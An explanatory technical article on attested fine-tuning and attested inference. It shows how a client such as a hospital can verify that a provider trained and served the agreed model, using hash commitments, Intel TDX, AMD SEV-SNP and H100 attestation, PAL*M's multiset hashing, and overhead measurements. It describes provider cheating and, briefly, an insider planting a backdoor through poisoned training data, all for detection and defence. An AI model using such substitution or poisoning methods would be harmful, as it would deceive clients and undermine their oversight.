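# Attested Fine-Tuning and Attested Inference: Proving How a Model Was Adapted and How It Answered

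## What a provider is asked to prove, and the tools for proving it

Attested fine-tuning and attested inference are ways for a provider, the party that runs an AI model, to show what it ran. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, and inference is running the trained model to produce an answer. The client, who pays for the model or uses it, usually doesn't see the machines that do this work, so the client has only the provider's word that it matched the order. Attestation is checkable evidence that a stated computation was run. The verifier, who checks this evidence, is often the client but can also be an outside auditor.

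Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. It chooses a closed model, whose developer keeps its contents secret. The hospital uploads 100,000 past records and pays the provider to fine-tune the model on them. It then sends questions through an API, an interface that lets its software call the provider's over the network. The hospital never holds the model and receives only a name for the new version and the text of its answers.

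### How a model learns and answers

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. In each training step, the provider's software runs a small batch of records through the model and measures how far the predictions are from the wanted text. It then computes a gradient to find which change to each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. A component called the optimizer sets the size of the move and stores some information from earlier steps. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them.

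The model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A sampling rule governs the draw, and its best-known setting is the temperature T. Token i gets a probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ/T), so a low temperature favours the top candidates. The draw also depends on a random seed, so an honest provider can give two different answers to the same question, and the hospital learns little by asking twice.

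### What could change without the client's knowledge

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) lists ways a fine-tuning job can depart from its contract. The provider can train less than agreed. In the paper's example, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples but gets one pass over 50,000. At 16 samples a step, that is 3,125 steps instead of 18,750, or a sixth of the work. The resulting model may pass a rough check but still do worse on rare cases, such as a hospital's unusual patients. The provider can also start from a weaker base model, or switch to a cheaper one partway through. Someone can also alter the data. For example, a malicious employee could add samples that plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase occurs, and delete them once training ends.

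More can change at answering time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving individual API answers, lists these among the realistic cheats:

- a smaller, older or distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger one)
- quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save money and changes its outputs slightly
- skipped layers, or a shortened context, so that the model never sees part of the input
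- a different system prompt (the hidden instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's text) or a smaller budget for reasoning
- a stored reply to an earlier, similar request

Jin and colleagues add a risk that only fine-tuning customers face. The provider may serve the base model under the name of the fine-tuned version the client paid for.

Even an honest provider has reasons to want evidence, because users can receive output from the wrong model, or altered text, without any fraud on the provider's part. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant without notice or ill intent. Third parties may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute a cheaper model, and attackers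 who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

### Why the answers alone do not settle it

Output text alone can be poor evidence of which model a provider ran. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantized versions, with 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, which is about chance, although the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 percent at telling different models apart. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, because a one-line system prompt can make it give a different one. And a provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

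Text-only audits have improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect a provider that diverts only a fraction of requests. The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely the advertised model would be to produce it, fits a single temperature to the whole batch to account for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the remaining outliers. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 200 requests, the audit detected a 10 percent diversion at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

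In one of the three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. The audit never caught a 10 percent diversion to it, even with 400 requests. The method also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights for scoring, so it cannot help the hospital, whose model is closed. Even when it works, it gives only statistical grounds for suspecting a service and cannot show which model wrote a particular letter.

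### Fingerprints and signatures

Better evidence starts with the hash, a short fingerprint of data. Anyone can compute a file's hash, changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. By publishing a hash, the provider commits to a set of weights without revealing them and cannot later pass off other weights as the same. If the data is short or guessable, an outsider could hash every likely value and look for a match. The usual fix is to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

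A digital signature is made with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message was signed with that private key and hasn't been altered since, but the signature doesn't show that the message is true. Attestation therefore has to rest on more than the provider's word. Even if a provider signed a receipt for every answer, each receipt would still be, as Song observes, a statement by the party under suspicion.

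### The two claims

The hospital needs evidence for two statements.

*Fine-tuning: these final weights came from this base model, trained on this dataset by this procedure with these settings.*

*Inference: this output came from these weights, run on this input under this sampling rule.*

Jin and colleagues make the fine-tuning claim exact by treating it as a chain. Write θ₀ for the base weights, whose hash the provider has published in advance, and sₜ for the optimizer's memory at step t. Each step must then satisfy

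(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Update(θₜ, sₜ, gₜ, η),

where gₜ is the gradient computed on the agreed batch and η stands for settings such as the learning rate. The claim is true if the agreed number of these updates on the agreed dataset leads from θ₀ to the weights that the provider delivers. It concerns process only. A provider that skipped a tenth of the steps and ended up with an equally good model would still have broken it.

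*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same claims as lists of hashes. Its evidence for fine-tuning covers the original model, the resulting model, the training settings, the type of optimization, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and, where the job uses one, the dataset. Its evidence for a single answer covers the question, the model, the tokenizer and the response. The second list has no separate entry for the sampling rule, so a verifier who cares about temperature or a penalty on repeated words has to find the rule in the software that produced the answer. Song's version of the claim does commit the provider to the sampling rule, along with hidden prompts and the weights, so two services can both advertise "verified inference" and mean different things by it.

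Either claim alone is of little use to the hospital. If the provider proves only the fine-tuning claim, the hospital knows that a properly trained model with a known hash exists, but its questions may still go to the base model. If the provider proves only the inference claim, the hospital knows that every answer comes from weights with a certain hash, but the proof would also pass if those were the weights that got a sixth of the training or the ones with the backdoor. Chantasantitam and colleagues propose combining the proofs through a shared hash. If the final weights in the fine-tuning evidence have the same hash as the weights in the inference evidence, the hospital can trace a discharge letter back through the model to its own records.

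Some clients need only one of the two claims. A client that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one anybody can download), takes the finished weights from the provider and runs them itself needs only the fine-tuning claim. A client that uses a published model unchanged can hash the public files, so it needs only the inference claim. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, the inference claim would also let an auditor check that the model now in service is the one that outside evaluators tested.

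### Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. Some designs protect a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their software. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor also has a confidential mode, which can protect the heavy arithmetic of a large model. A TEE also records measurements, which are hashes of the software it loads and, if the designers arrange it, of data and weights. It can issue these in a signed report called a quote. The verifier compares these measurements with reference values, the measurements it expects to see, which it must get from someone it trusts. The signature depends on a key that the chip maker vouches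 for. This key is called a trust root because the verifier has to accept it without anyone else vouching for it.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It needs no special chip. Here the provider would prove that it holds weights matching a published commitment and that running them on a given input produces a given output. Roughly, the provider rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that a false computation would almost certainly fail.

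The zero-knowledge property matters a great deal for closed models. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system whose main proof is not zero-knowledge and reveals some values from the computation to the verifier. This is harmless for open-weight models, but about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A busy service could reach that number quickly if it proved every answer.

### Integrity and confidentiality

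Everything so far concerns integrity, which means that the right computation ran. Confidentiality, which means that nobody saw the data, is a separate property. The two are easy to confuse because vendors sell the same hardware for both. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the confidential use, in which the client sends an encrypted prompt to a TEE and only the code running inside can read it. The client checks a quote before sending anything, to learn which code that is.

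The hospital wants its patient records kept private and proof that the right model processed them, but it can get one without the other. A TEE could keep every record private while running a heavily quantized model in place of the right one. A provider could prove mathematically that the right model wrote a letter after reading the patient's file in the clear. Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind described above hide the provider's weights from the client, but they don't hide the client's prompt from the provider.

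Some audits need both properties. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps its test questions secret, but both need to know that the agreed test ran. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs (2026)* uses methods built for privacy to verify inference with little overhead.

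### Four kinds of evidence

A provider can run the job in a TEE, whose hardware signs a report of what it ran. It can record a fine-tuning run on ordinary machines and let the verifier choose pieces to replay, meaning to recompute and compare with the record. It can let someone re-run an answer, or check it against small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, as *TOPLOC* does. Or it can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Any comparison with a second run has to allow for nondeterminism, the small numerical differences between honest runs of the same computation that arise because computer arithmetic rounds and the order of additions can vary.

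The four differ in what they ask of the verifier:

| Evidence | The verifier must trust | The verifier must hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed hardware report | The chip maker's keys, firmware and design, and the source of the reference values | The quote, the reference values and the chip maker's public key |
| Recorded run, replayed in samples | The TEE that does the recomputing, and the published hash of the base model | Hashes from the run, and the client's own dataset |
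| Re-run answer | Its own machine, and its copy of the weights | The weights, the full plain text including hidden prompts, and the seed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof | The commitment to the model, the request, the response and the proof |

The entry for recorded runs follows the design of Jin and colleagues, who put the recomputation inside a TEE on the provider's premises because their clients are not allowed to see the weights. Re-running an answer has the simplest logic of the four and doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but the verifier needs the most material. The hospital has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, so it could use this kind of evidence only through an auditor to whom the provider had given access to both. It would then be relying on the auditor's word instead of the provider's.

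## How hardware attestation works, from chip key to verified report

Suppose the hospital's provider runs the discharge-letter model on a server with an Intel processor that supports TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU). The provider owns the server and controls most of its software, including the hypervisor, the program that starts and manages virtual machines. All the evidence reaches the hospital through the provider, so the hardware has to produce a report that the provider cannot forge or edit.

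### Measuring the virtual machine

The provider tells the hypervisor to launch a confidential virtual machine from a chosen image. The hypervisor loads the image, but the TDX module measures it by hashing the machine's initial contents into a register called MRTD. The TDX module is Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and isolates confidential machines from the hypervisor.

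MRTD covers only the starting state, which *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes as the initial configuration and the firmware image. Four more registers, the RTMRs, hold measurements of what the machine loads afterwards, such as the operating system. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives the rule for adding an entry:

new RTMR = SHA384(old RTMR ‖ value)

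SHA384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add entries to the register but can't remove them, and the register's final value depends on every entry and their order. A verifier who receives the list of entries can recompute the register and detect a missing or altered entry.

Software inside the virtual machine then requests a report from the TDX module and can include up to 64 bytes of its own data in a field called REPORTDATA. The field has room for two 256-bit hashes, so the software usually stores the hash of a longer document there. In the design of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the field holds the requested operation, a challenge from the client, and hashes of the inputs and outputs, which is how a quote comes to cover datasets and weights. The hardware does not interpret these bytes. The quote shows that they came from a virtual machine with the stated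 measurements, but their accuracy depends on the software that wrote them.

### From report to quote

The TDX module returns a TDREPORT, which contains the measurements, REPORTDATA and the version of the platform's firmware. The processor adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that requires a secret key to compute or check. Only protected software on the same machine can use that key, so the hospital cannot check the TDREPORT directly.

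A program called the quoting enclave turns the TDREPORT into a signed quote that an outsider can check. The enclave runs under SGX, Intel's technology for protecting a single program. Because the enclave is outside the confidential virtual machine, the TDREPORT has to reach it through the hypervisor. The enclave first checks the TDREPORT's MAC, and this check fails if the hypervisor has changed anything. It then signs the contents with its attestation key.

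Intel (2023) explains why a verifier can accept that key. The quoting enclave generates the key pair and sends the public half to another Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. This enclave confirms that the request came from the same machine and signs the public key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which only it can derive. The PCK is unique to the processor and its patch level. Intel publishes a certificate for the PCK that leads back to Intel's root certificate, so a verifier that holds the root can follow the signatures down to the quote. The chain also shows that the machine's firmware is at least as recent as the patch level in the certificate.

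### The GPU's report

The quote covers the processor and the virtual machine, but the heavy arithmetic runs on the GPU, and the provider could tap the connection to it. According to the documentation for Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, a GPU is not a complete TEE by itself, because the confidential virtual machine has to establish trust in it and manage what reaches it (Intel, 2026).

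NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPU attestation works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) works out much of the rest from intercepted communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware before running it. It then derives an attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of the firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for that attestation key.

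The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a protocol that hardware components use to identify themselves and agree on encryption keys. The driver and GPU establish a shared secret and, on an H100, derive 44 keys from it to protect data crossing the untrusted connection between them. They use separate keys for different kinds and directions of traffic.

Verification software in the virtual machine then requests the GPU's certificates and report. The attestation key signs the report, which holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The software reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the software rejects the GPU; otherwise, the user can switch the GPU into its ready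 state.

The client can also leave the comparison to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* describes how NRAS takes the GPU's evidence, fetches the reference values from a separate NVIDIA service and returns a signed result. Running a verifier locally removes only part of the client's dependence on NVIDIA. Intel Trust Authority offers a local verifier, for example, but Intel notes that this verifier still gets its reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA.

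Large models need several GPUs, but the H100 system that Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine. Intel Trust Authority now accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, for both the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation.

### Joining the two reports

A genuine quote and a genuine GPU report do not by themselves show that the two chips are working together, because a dishonest provider could pair a quote from one server with a GPU report from another.

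*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that nests the GPU's report inside the quote through the REPORTDATA field. Since the field holds only 64 bytes, in practice it contains a hash of the report. The quote's signature then covers both reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues also include the SPDM session setup in the quote, which ties later traffic to the GPU that passed the check. Intel Trust Authority instead collects the two pieces of evidence separately, checks the quote, sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and puts both results into one signed token.

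All three approaches depend on the software inside the virtual machine to accept a report only from the GPU it is actually connected to. The verifier can rely on this only if it knows that software and finds the software's correct measurement in the quote.

### What the verifier checks

The hospital, or an auditor acting for it, now has the quote, the GPU's report and the certificates. It can check them in this order:

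1. The verifier follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel's root certificate and from the GPU's report up to NVIDIA's. It needs its own copies of both roots. If it accepted whatever root arrived with the evidence, an attacker could send a fake root along with a complete fake chain.

2. It checks firmware versions and revocation. Intel supplies information on patch levels, the identity of the genuine quoting enclave and lists of revoked certificates. The verifier should set a minimum patch level, because a machine with outdated firmware can produce a perfectly valid signature and still have a known flaw. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate.

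3. It looks for a nonce, a random number that the client sent with the request. The same number should appear in the fresh evidence. Without this check, the provider could replay an old quote from a machine that has since changed.

4. It compares the measurements of the virtual machine and the TDX module with reference values, and does the same for the GPU. It also confirms that debugging is off, since debug mode can let the machine's owner watch what happens inside.

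5. It checks the link between the two reports. If the design puts a hash of the GPU's report in REPORTDATA, the verifier recomputes the hash and compares. It treats anything else that the software committed to, such as a public key or the hash of an answer, in the same way.

Passing these checks gives the verifier evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends partly on how current the reference values are. An old list of these values may still approve a software version its author has withdrawn because of a security flaw.

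### How AMD SEV-SNP differs

AMD's version has fewer steps because it needs no quoting enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, which measures the virtual machine as it loads and signs the report directly. The signing key is derived from secrets in the chip's fuses and the firmware version, so a firmware update changes the key. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key.

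The software can again add 64 bytes of its own data. The main measurement is a single launch digest, which covers the content, position and order of the memory pages the Secure Processor loads. These pages typically contain the firmware and the operating system's kernel and its settings. The digest doesn't cover files the machine later reads from disk or code it downloads. AMD's report has no equivalent of Intel's RTMRs, so the measured software has to check later components itself or put their hashes in the 64-byte field.

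AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor then blocks the launch if the real measurement differs. Without this option, a verifier detects a modified image only after the image has started running. A verifier can also accept any image signed by a chosen party. It then doesn't have to track every new hash, but it must trust the signer.

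### A worked design for inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, shows how to build an inference service around hardware attestation. The paper calls its design "a sketch, or reference design" and notes that its discussion of threats is not a comprehensive security review. It covers only inference and leaves fine-tuning out of scope.

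The design has three parts. The first is the inference service, where a program in a TEE runs the model and ordinary programs outside the TEE carry its messages. The second is a procedure for encrypting the weights before they are stored on the provider's machines. The third is the environment in which developers build the program. The program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models. It contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained the image could extract them.

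The loader must get the key that decrypts the weights without revealing it to the provider that owns the server. The model's owner keeps this key in a key management system (KMS). The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends a quote that includes a temporary public key. The KMS verifies the quote, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the loader has the matching private key, so the provider's software, which relays these messages, cannot read the weights' key.

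The arrangement is only as secure as the KMS. A cloud provider's own KMS is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. The model owner can avoid this by running a KMS on its own machine, but the owner then has to secure the network connection and write correct code for checking quotes. A KMS inside the TEE keeps the key there from the moment it is created, but is harder to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent private storage. Wherever the KMS runs, its owner has to withdraw access from old versions of the loader. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, present a valid quote and use the flaw to steal the weights.

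The KMS also needs measurements specific enough to distinguish one program from another. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which one confidential virtual machine runs several containers, or separately packaged programs. The launch measurement covers the machine but none of the containers that start later, so two different containers produce the same launch measurement. If the key broker checked only this measurement, either container could obtain the other's keys. The company's system must therefore identify the program requesting a key before releasing it.

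Key release mainly protects the model's owner. It does less for the hospital, because a measurement of a general-purpose loader doesn't identify the model it has loaded. The provider could run the approved loader with the base model's weights, and the measurement would still match. To support the inference claim, the loader also has to hash the weights and put that hash in the quote.

The timing of attestation also limits the evidence it provides. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to individual requests. A service that works this way gives the hospital evidence about the machine that answers its questions but no separate quote for each letter, so the hospital needs another way to know that a letter came from that machine.

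### Tying the quote to a connection

The connection can supply this. Websites and online services normally identify themselves through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, using a certificate and its matching long-term private key. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that a valid certificate and a valid quote are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. A provider could show the hospital a genuine quote from a protected machine while sending the hospital's questions to an ordinary server running a cheaper model.

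To prevent this, the software in the TEE puts a hash of the connection's public key in REPORTDATA. The client checks this hash against the key the server is using. If they match, and the private key has stayed inside the TEE, the connection ends inside the attested machine.

Many designs bind the quote to a key that serves many connections, so anyone who stole that key might be able to pose as the attested machine. TLSLatch, a system built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, instead attests the temporary key material that the server creates for each TLS connection. Software on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until the attestation check succeeds.

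Large services place a gateway in front of their machines, and it often decrypts the TLS connection before forwarding the request. In one version of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the provider does this and can read the client's prompt. In the other, which the hospital would want, the client encrypts the prompt with a public key from the quote, so the gateway can't read it.

### Giving a measurement a meaning

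The verifier also needs to know what the reference values stand for, because the hospital cannot tell from a hash alone what a program does. If the provider supplies both the program and its reference value, a match shows only that the provider is running the program it named.

Published source code helps if outsiders can reproduce the hash from it. They need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside a file, or a software library without a fixed version, is enough to change the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the requirement to every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. One party publishes its build, and the others build the program themselves and compare the results.

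Where this isn't possible, the paper suggests using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using a program that a third party has already built and checked. With either option, the client relies on someone else's examination. Even a perfect reproducible build shows only that the program matches its source code, so someone still has to read the code to check, for example, whether it hashes the weights it loads.

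Frequent software changes also make it possible for a provider to publish a trustworthy program for general use but give one client the reference value of a modified version. A public transparency log makes this harder to hide. The log lists software releases and their hashes, and the publisher can add entries but can't quietly remove them. If clients accept only measurements in the log, and outsiders check that everyone sees the same log, the provider must expose the modified version to public inspection before using it. The log doesn't establish that any entry is safe, so it works only if people examine the entries.

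### Who the verifier has to trust

Together, these steps replace the provider's word with a longer list of trust roots:

| Trust root | What the verifier takes on trust |
| --- | --- |
| Chip makers: Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | The chips isolate and measure as described, and the makers keep their signing keys secret and certify only genuine chips |
| Firmware, including the TDX module and Intel's signing enclaves | It measures correctly, protects its keys and has no exploitable flaw |
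| Verification service, such as Intel Trust Authority or NRAS | It carries out the checks and reports the true result |
| Author of the software in the virtual machine | The program does what its author claims, including recording the right hashes |
| Publisher of reference values | The approved hashes belong to genuine and acceptable software |
| Whoever has physical access to the server | They do not attack the running hardware |

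Asad and colleagues point to the last row. AMD's design treats the hypervisor as hostile but assumes that whoever hosts the machine will not mount invasive physical attacks on it. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and hosts the machine, so the hospital would have to trust the provider's staff with the hardware while distrusting the provider's software.

Some organisations appear in several rows. For example, NVIDIA makes the H100, writes its firmware, publishes the reference values and, if the client uses NRAS, checks the report. Most of the firmware is closed, so it is hard for anyone else to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues could not determine which of two components inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents named different ones.

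The hospital can shorten the list by running its own verifier, although it will still need revocation data and GPU reference values from the makers. It gains more by checking who wrote the software and who published the reference values, because the provider may have done both. In that case the chip makers vouch for the hardware, but the hospital must take the provider's word for what the program does unless it or an auditor can inspect the source and reproduce the build.

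## Fine-tuning and answering inside protected hardware: what is recorded and what it costs

A quote about a fine-tuning job is only as informative as the hashes that the software in the confidential virtual machine puts into it. PAL*M, a system Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, specifies which hashes to collect for large language models and runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100.

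Laminator, an earlier system by three of the same authors, ran a machine-learning job inside a single SGX enclave and returned the hashes of its inputs and outputs in a quote. This works for small classifiers on an ordinary processor, but a language model needs a GPU, and its dataset may not fit in protected memory. Atlas, another earlier system, covers a model's whole lifecycle. Each party that processes a dataset or a model attests to its inputs and outputs, then publishes the evidence in a transparency log. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Atlas's attestations do not cover the GPU's work. Atlas also hashes datasets only as whole files, which leaves a gap if the training software later reads single records from an untrusted disk.

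### What the reports record

PAL*M defines each kind of evidence by an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning the relation is

tuned model = Opt(base model, tokenizer, settings, dataset)

The software hashes everything in this relation, including an identifier that selects Opt from a fixed list of procedures, and adds the GPU's attestation report. The dataset is optional because the same definition covers quantization, which may not need one. A job that continues training an existing LoRA adapter (small matrices added to the model) also takes that adapter as an input.

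For a single answer the relation is

response = Model(Tokenizer(question))

and the software again hashes every item and adds the GPU's report.

The hash of the settings lets the hospital check that the provider used the agreed settings. For example, if the agreed settings file specifies three passes over the records, a matching hash in the quote rules out a single pass, as long as the approved software follows the file. The software hashes a model only after loading it into protected memory. If it hashed the file on disk and loaded it later, the provider could swap the file in between and obtain a quote containing the right model's hash for a job that used a different model.

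In a chat, an answer also depends on the earlier exchanges, so session evidence adds a hash of the whole history of questions and responses. With single-answer evidence, a provider could run one question ten times and forward only the answer it liked best, with a valid quote. To address this, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire, or that they accept only session evidence, which also covers the earlier responses. A nonce is less useful for fine-tuning, because an auditor may want to check the report a year later and cannot have supplied a random number at the start. For fine-tuning, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a challenge based on a timestamp.

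### Linking one report to the next

The shared hash that joins a fine-tuning report to an inference report can join other steps in the same way. For a discharge letter, the chain could look like this:

| Report | Inputs it hashes | Output it hashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprocessing | The hospital's raw records | Prepared records |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, tokenizer, settings, prepared records | Tuned model |
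| Quantization, if the provider uses it | Tuned model, tokenizer, settings | Quantized model |
| Answer | Quantized model, tokenizer, question | Letter |

The hospital has the raw records, the question and the letter, so it can recompute those hashes itself. It compares the base model's hash with the one the developer published. For the steps in between, it only needs to check that the hashes match. The quantization row lets an honest provider serve a cheaper version openly, since the client can see that the model in use is a quantized copy of the one it paid for.

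A fine-tuning report can be linked to an inference report only if both programs hash the same object. With LoRA, a provider can merge the trained matrices into the base weights or keep them as a separate adapter that is applied when the model answers. Keeping the adapter separate is convenient when many clients share one base model. But if the serving program hashed only the base model, its reports would not show which client's adapter was active, or whether any was. The serving program therefore has to hash the adapter too, in the same form as the fine-tuning program did.

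### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

Some datasets are too large for protected memory. The Pile, a widely used training corpus, takes up more than 800 GB, and the virtual machine in the PAL*M tests had 128 GB. Common training libraries leave such a dataset on disk and fetch each record when they need it. If the software hashed the whole file before training, the provider, who controls the disk, could alter the records afterward. The software therefore has to hash each record as it reads it.

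An ordinary hash doesn't work well here. Training software usually reads records in random order, so that their order in the file does not bias the model, but a running hash depends on the order. For three records A, B and C,

hash(hash(hash(A) ‖ B) ‖ C) ≠ hash(hash(hash(C) ‖ A) ‖ B).

The hospital could not compute a reference value without knowing the random order in advance.

PAL*M uses a multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which repetition counts but order does not. The software turns each record into a number with a hash function h and multiplies the numbers together in a finite field. In the prototype this means multiplying them modulo a large prime q:

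MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, and the software appends the record's index i before hashing. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, and the software only has to keep the running product in memory.

A toy example with q = 101 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the hash function gives

h(A ‖ 1) = 17, h(B ‖ 2) = 29, h(C ‖ 3) = 44.

If the software reads A, B, C, it computes 17 · 29 = 493, which is 89 modulo 101, and then 89 · 44 = 3,916, which is 78. If it reads C, A, B, it computes 44 · 17 = 748, which is 41, and then 41 · 29 = 1,189, which is again 78. If the provider has altered record B and the altered record hashes to 63, the product becomes 17 · 63 · 44, which is 58 modulo 101. The hospital has computed 78 from its own copy, so it detects the change.

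The index guards against reordering. Suppose the software requests record 1 and the disk returns B, then it requests record 2 and the disk returns A. All three records are still genuine, so without indices the product would contain the same three factors as before. With indices, the software hashes B ‖ 1 and A ‖ 2, whose hashes are unrelated to the earlier ones. If these are 52 and 90, the product is 52 · 90 · 44, or 82 modulo 101, and the check fails. Such swaps matter because the order of training examples can affect properties of the model such as its fairness. Without the indices, a provider could choose that order by rearranging the disk's replies. The multiset hash doesn't record which random order the software chose, so the verifier still relies on the approved software to shuffle properly.

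About one alteration in a hundred would go unnoticed with a prime as small as 101, but the prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that anyone who got false records past the check would have found two different collections with the same multiset hash, which they assume is hard to do.

Their guarantee covers a job that reads every record exactly once. The formula counts repetitions, so three full passes would give the cube of the single-pass value, but the proof doesn't cover that case. For software that reads only part of a dataset, they suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the software check any one record against a single root value. The work per check grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

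The multiplications take between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds a record, whatever the job. Hashing the hospital's 100,000 records would take about four minutes, which is minor beside hours of fine-tuning but significant for quick jobs. The time to preprocess a dataset from disk rose 60 percent, from 236 seconds to 379. A variant based on elliptic curves nearly halved the hashing time in another test, but its running time depends on the data, so an observer could learn something about private records from the timing. The authors therefore recommend this variant only for public datasets.

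A verifier may have only an ordinary hash of the dataset, perhaps from a public registry. The software can then issue a binding report, which states that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash come from the same data.

### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. In the model, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor. Tamarin confirmed that the verifier accepts a quote only if the genuine quoting enclave signed it after checking that nobody had altered the report. It also confirmed that the virtual machine image named in an accepted quote is the one that was installed, and that the hashes match the inputs the software loaded and the output it computed. Finally, it confirmed that the attacker learns neither the secret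 keys nor any output marked as private.

These results assume that hashes and signatures cannot be broken and that the TDX module, the quoting enclave and PAL*M's own virtual machine behave as specified. The Tamarin model represents fine-tuning as an abstract function, so it would not reveal a bug in the Python code that computes the hashes. It also treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single unit and does not cover a provider that reassigns the GPU. The analysis excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use).

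For datasets on disk, the authors assume in Tamarin that two runs with the same multiset read the same sequence of records, and they prove this assumption by hand. The software in the Tamarin model requests records in numerical order, so the argument for random order also depends on the hand proof.

### What the evidence adds to a job

The experiments used one H100 with 94 GB of memory, and the authors averaged five runs of each job. For fine-tuning they trained LoRA adapters on a public set of about 52,000 instructions and responses. Their baseline was the same job on the same protected hardware, without the hashing and the reports. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

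| Job | Baseline | With PAL*M | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, dataset in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning, dataset on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 5.1% |
| Session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
| One answer | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |

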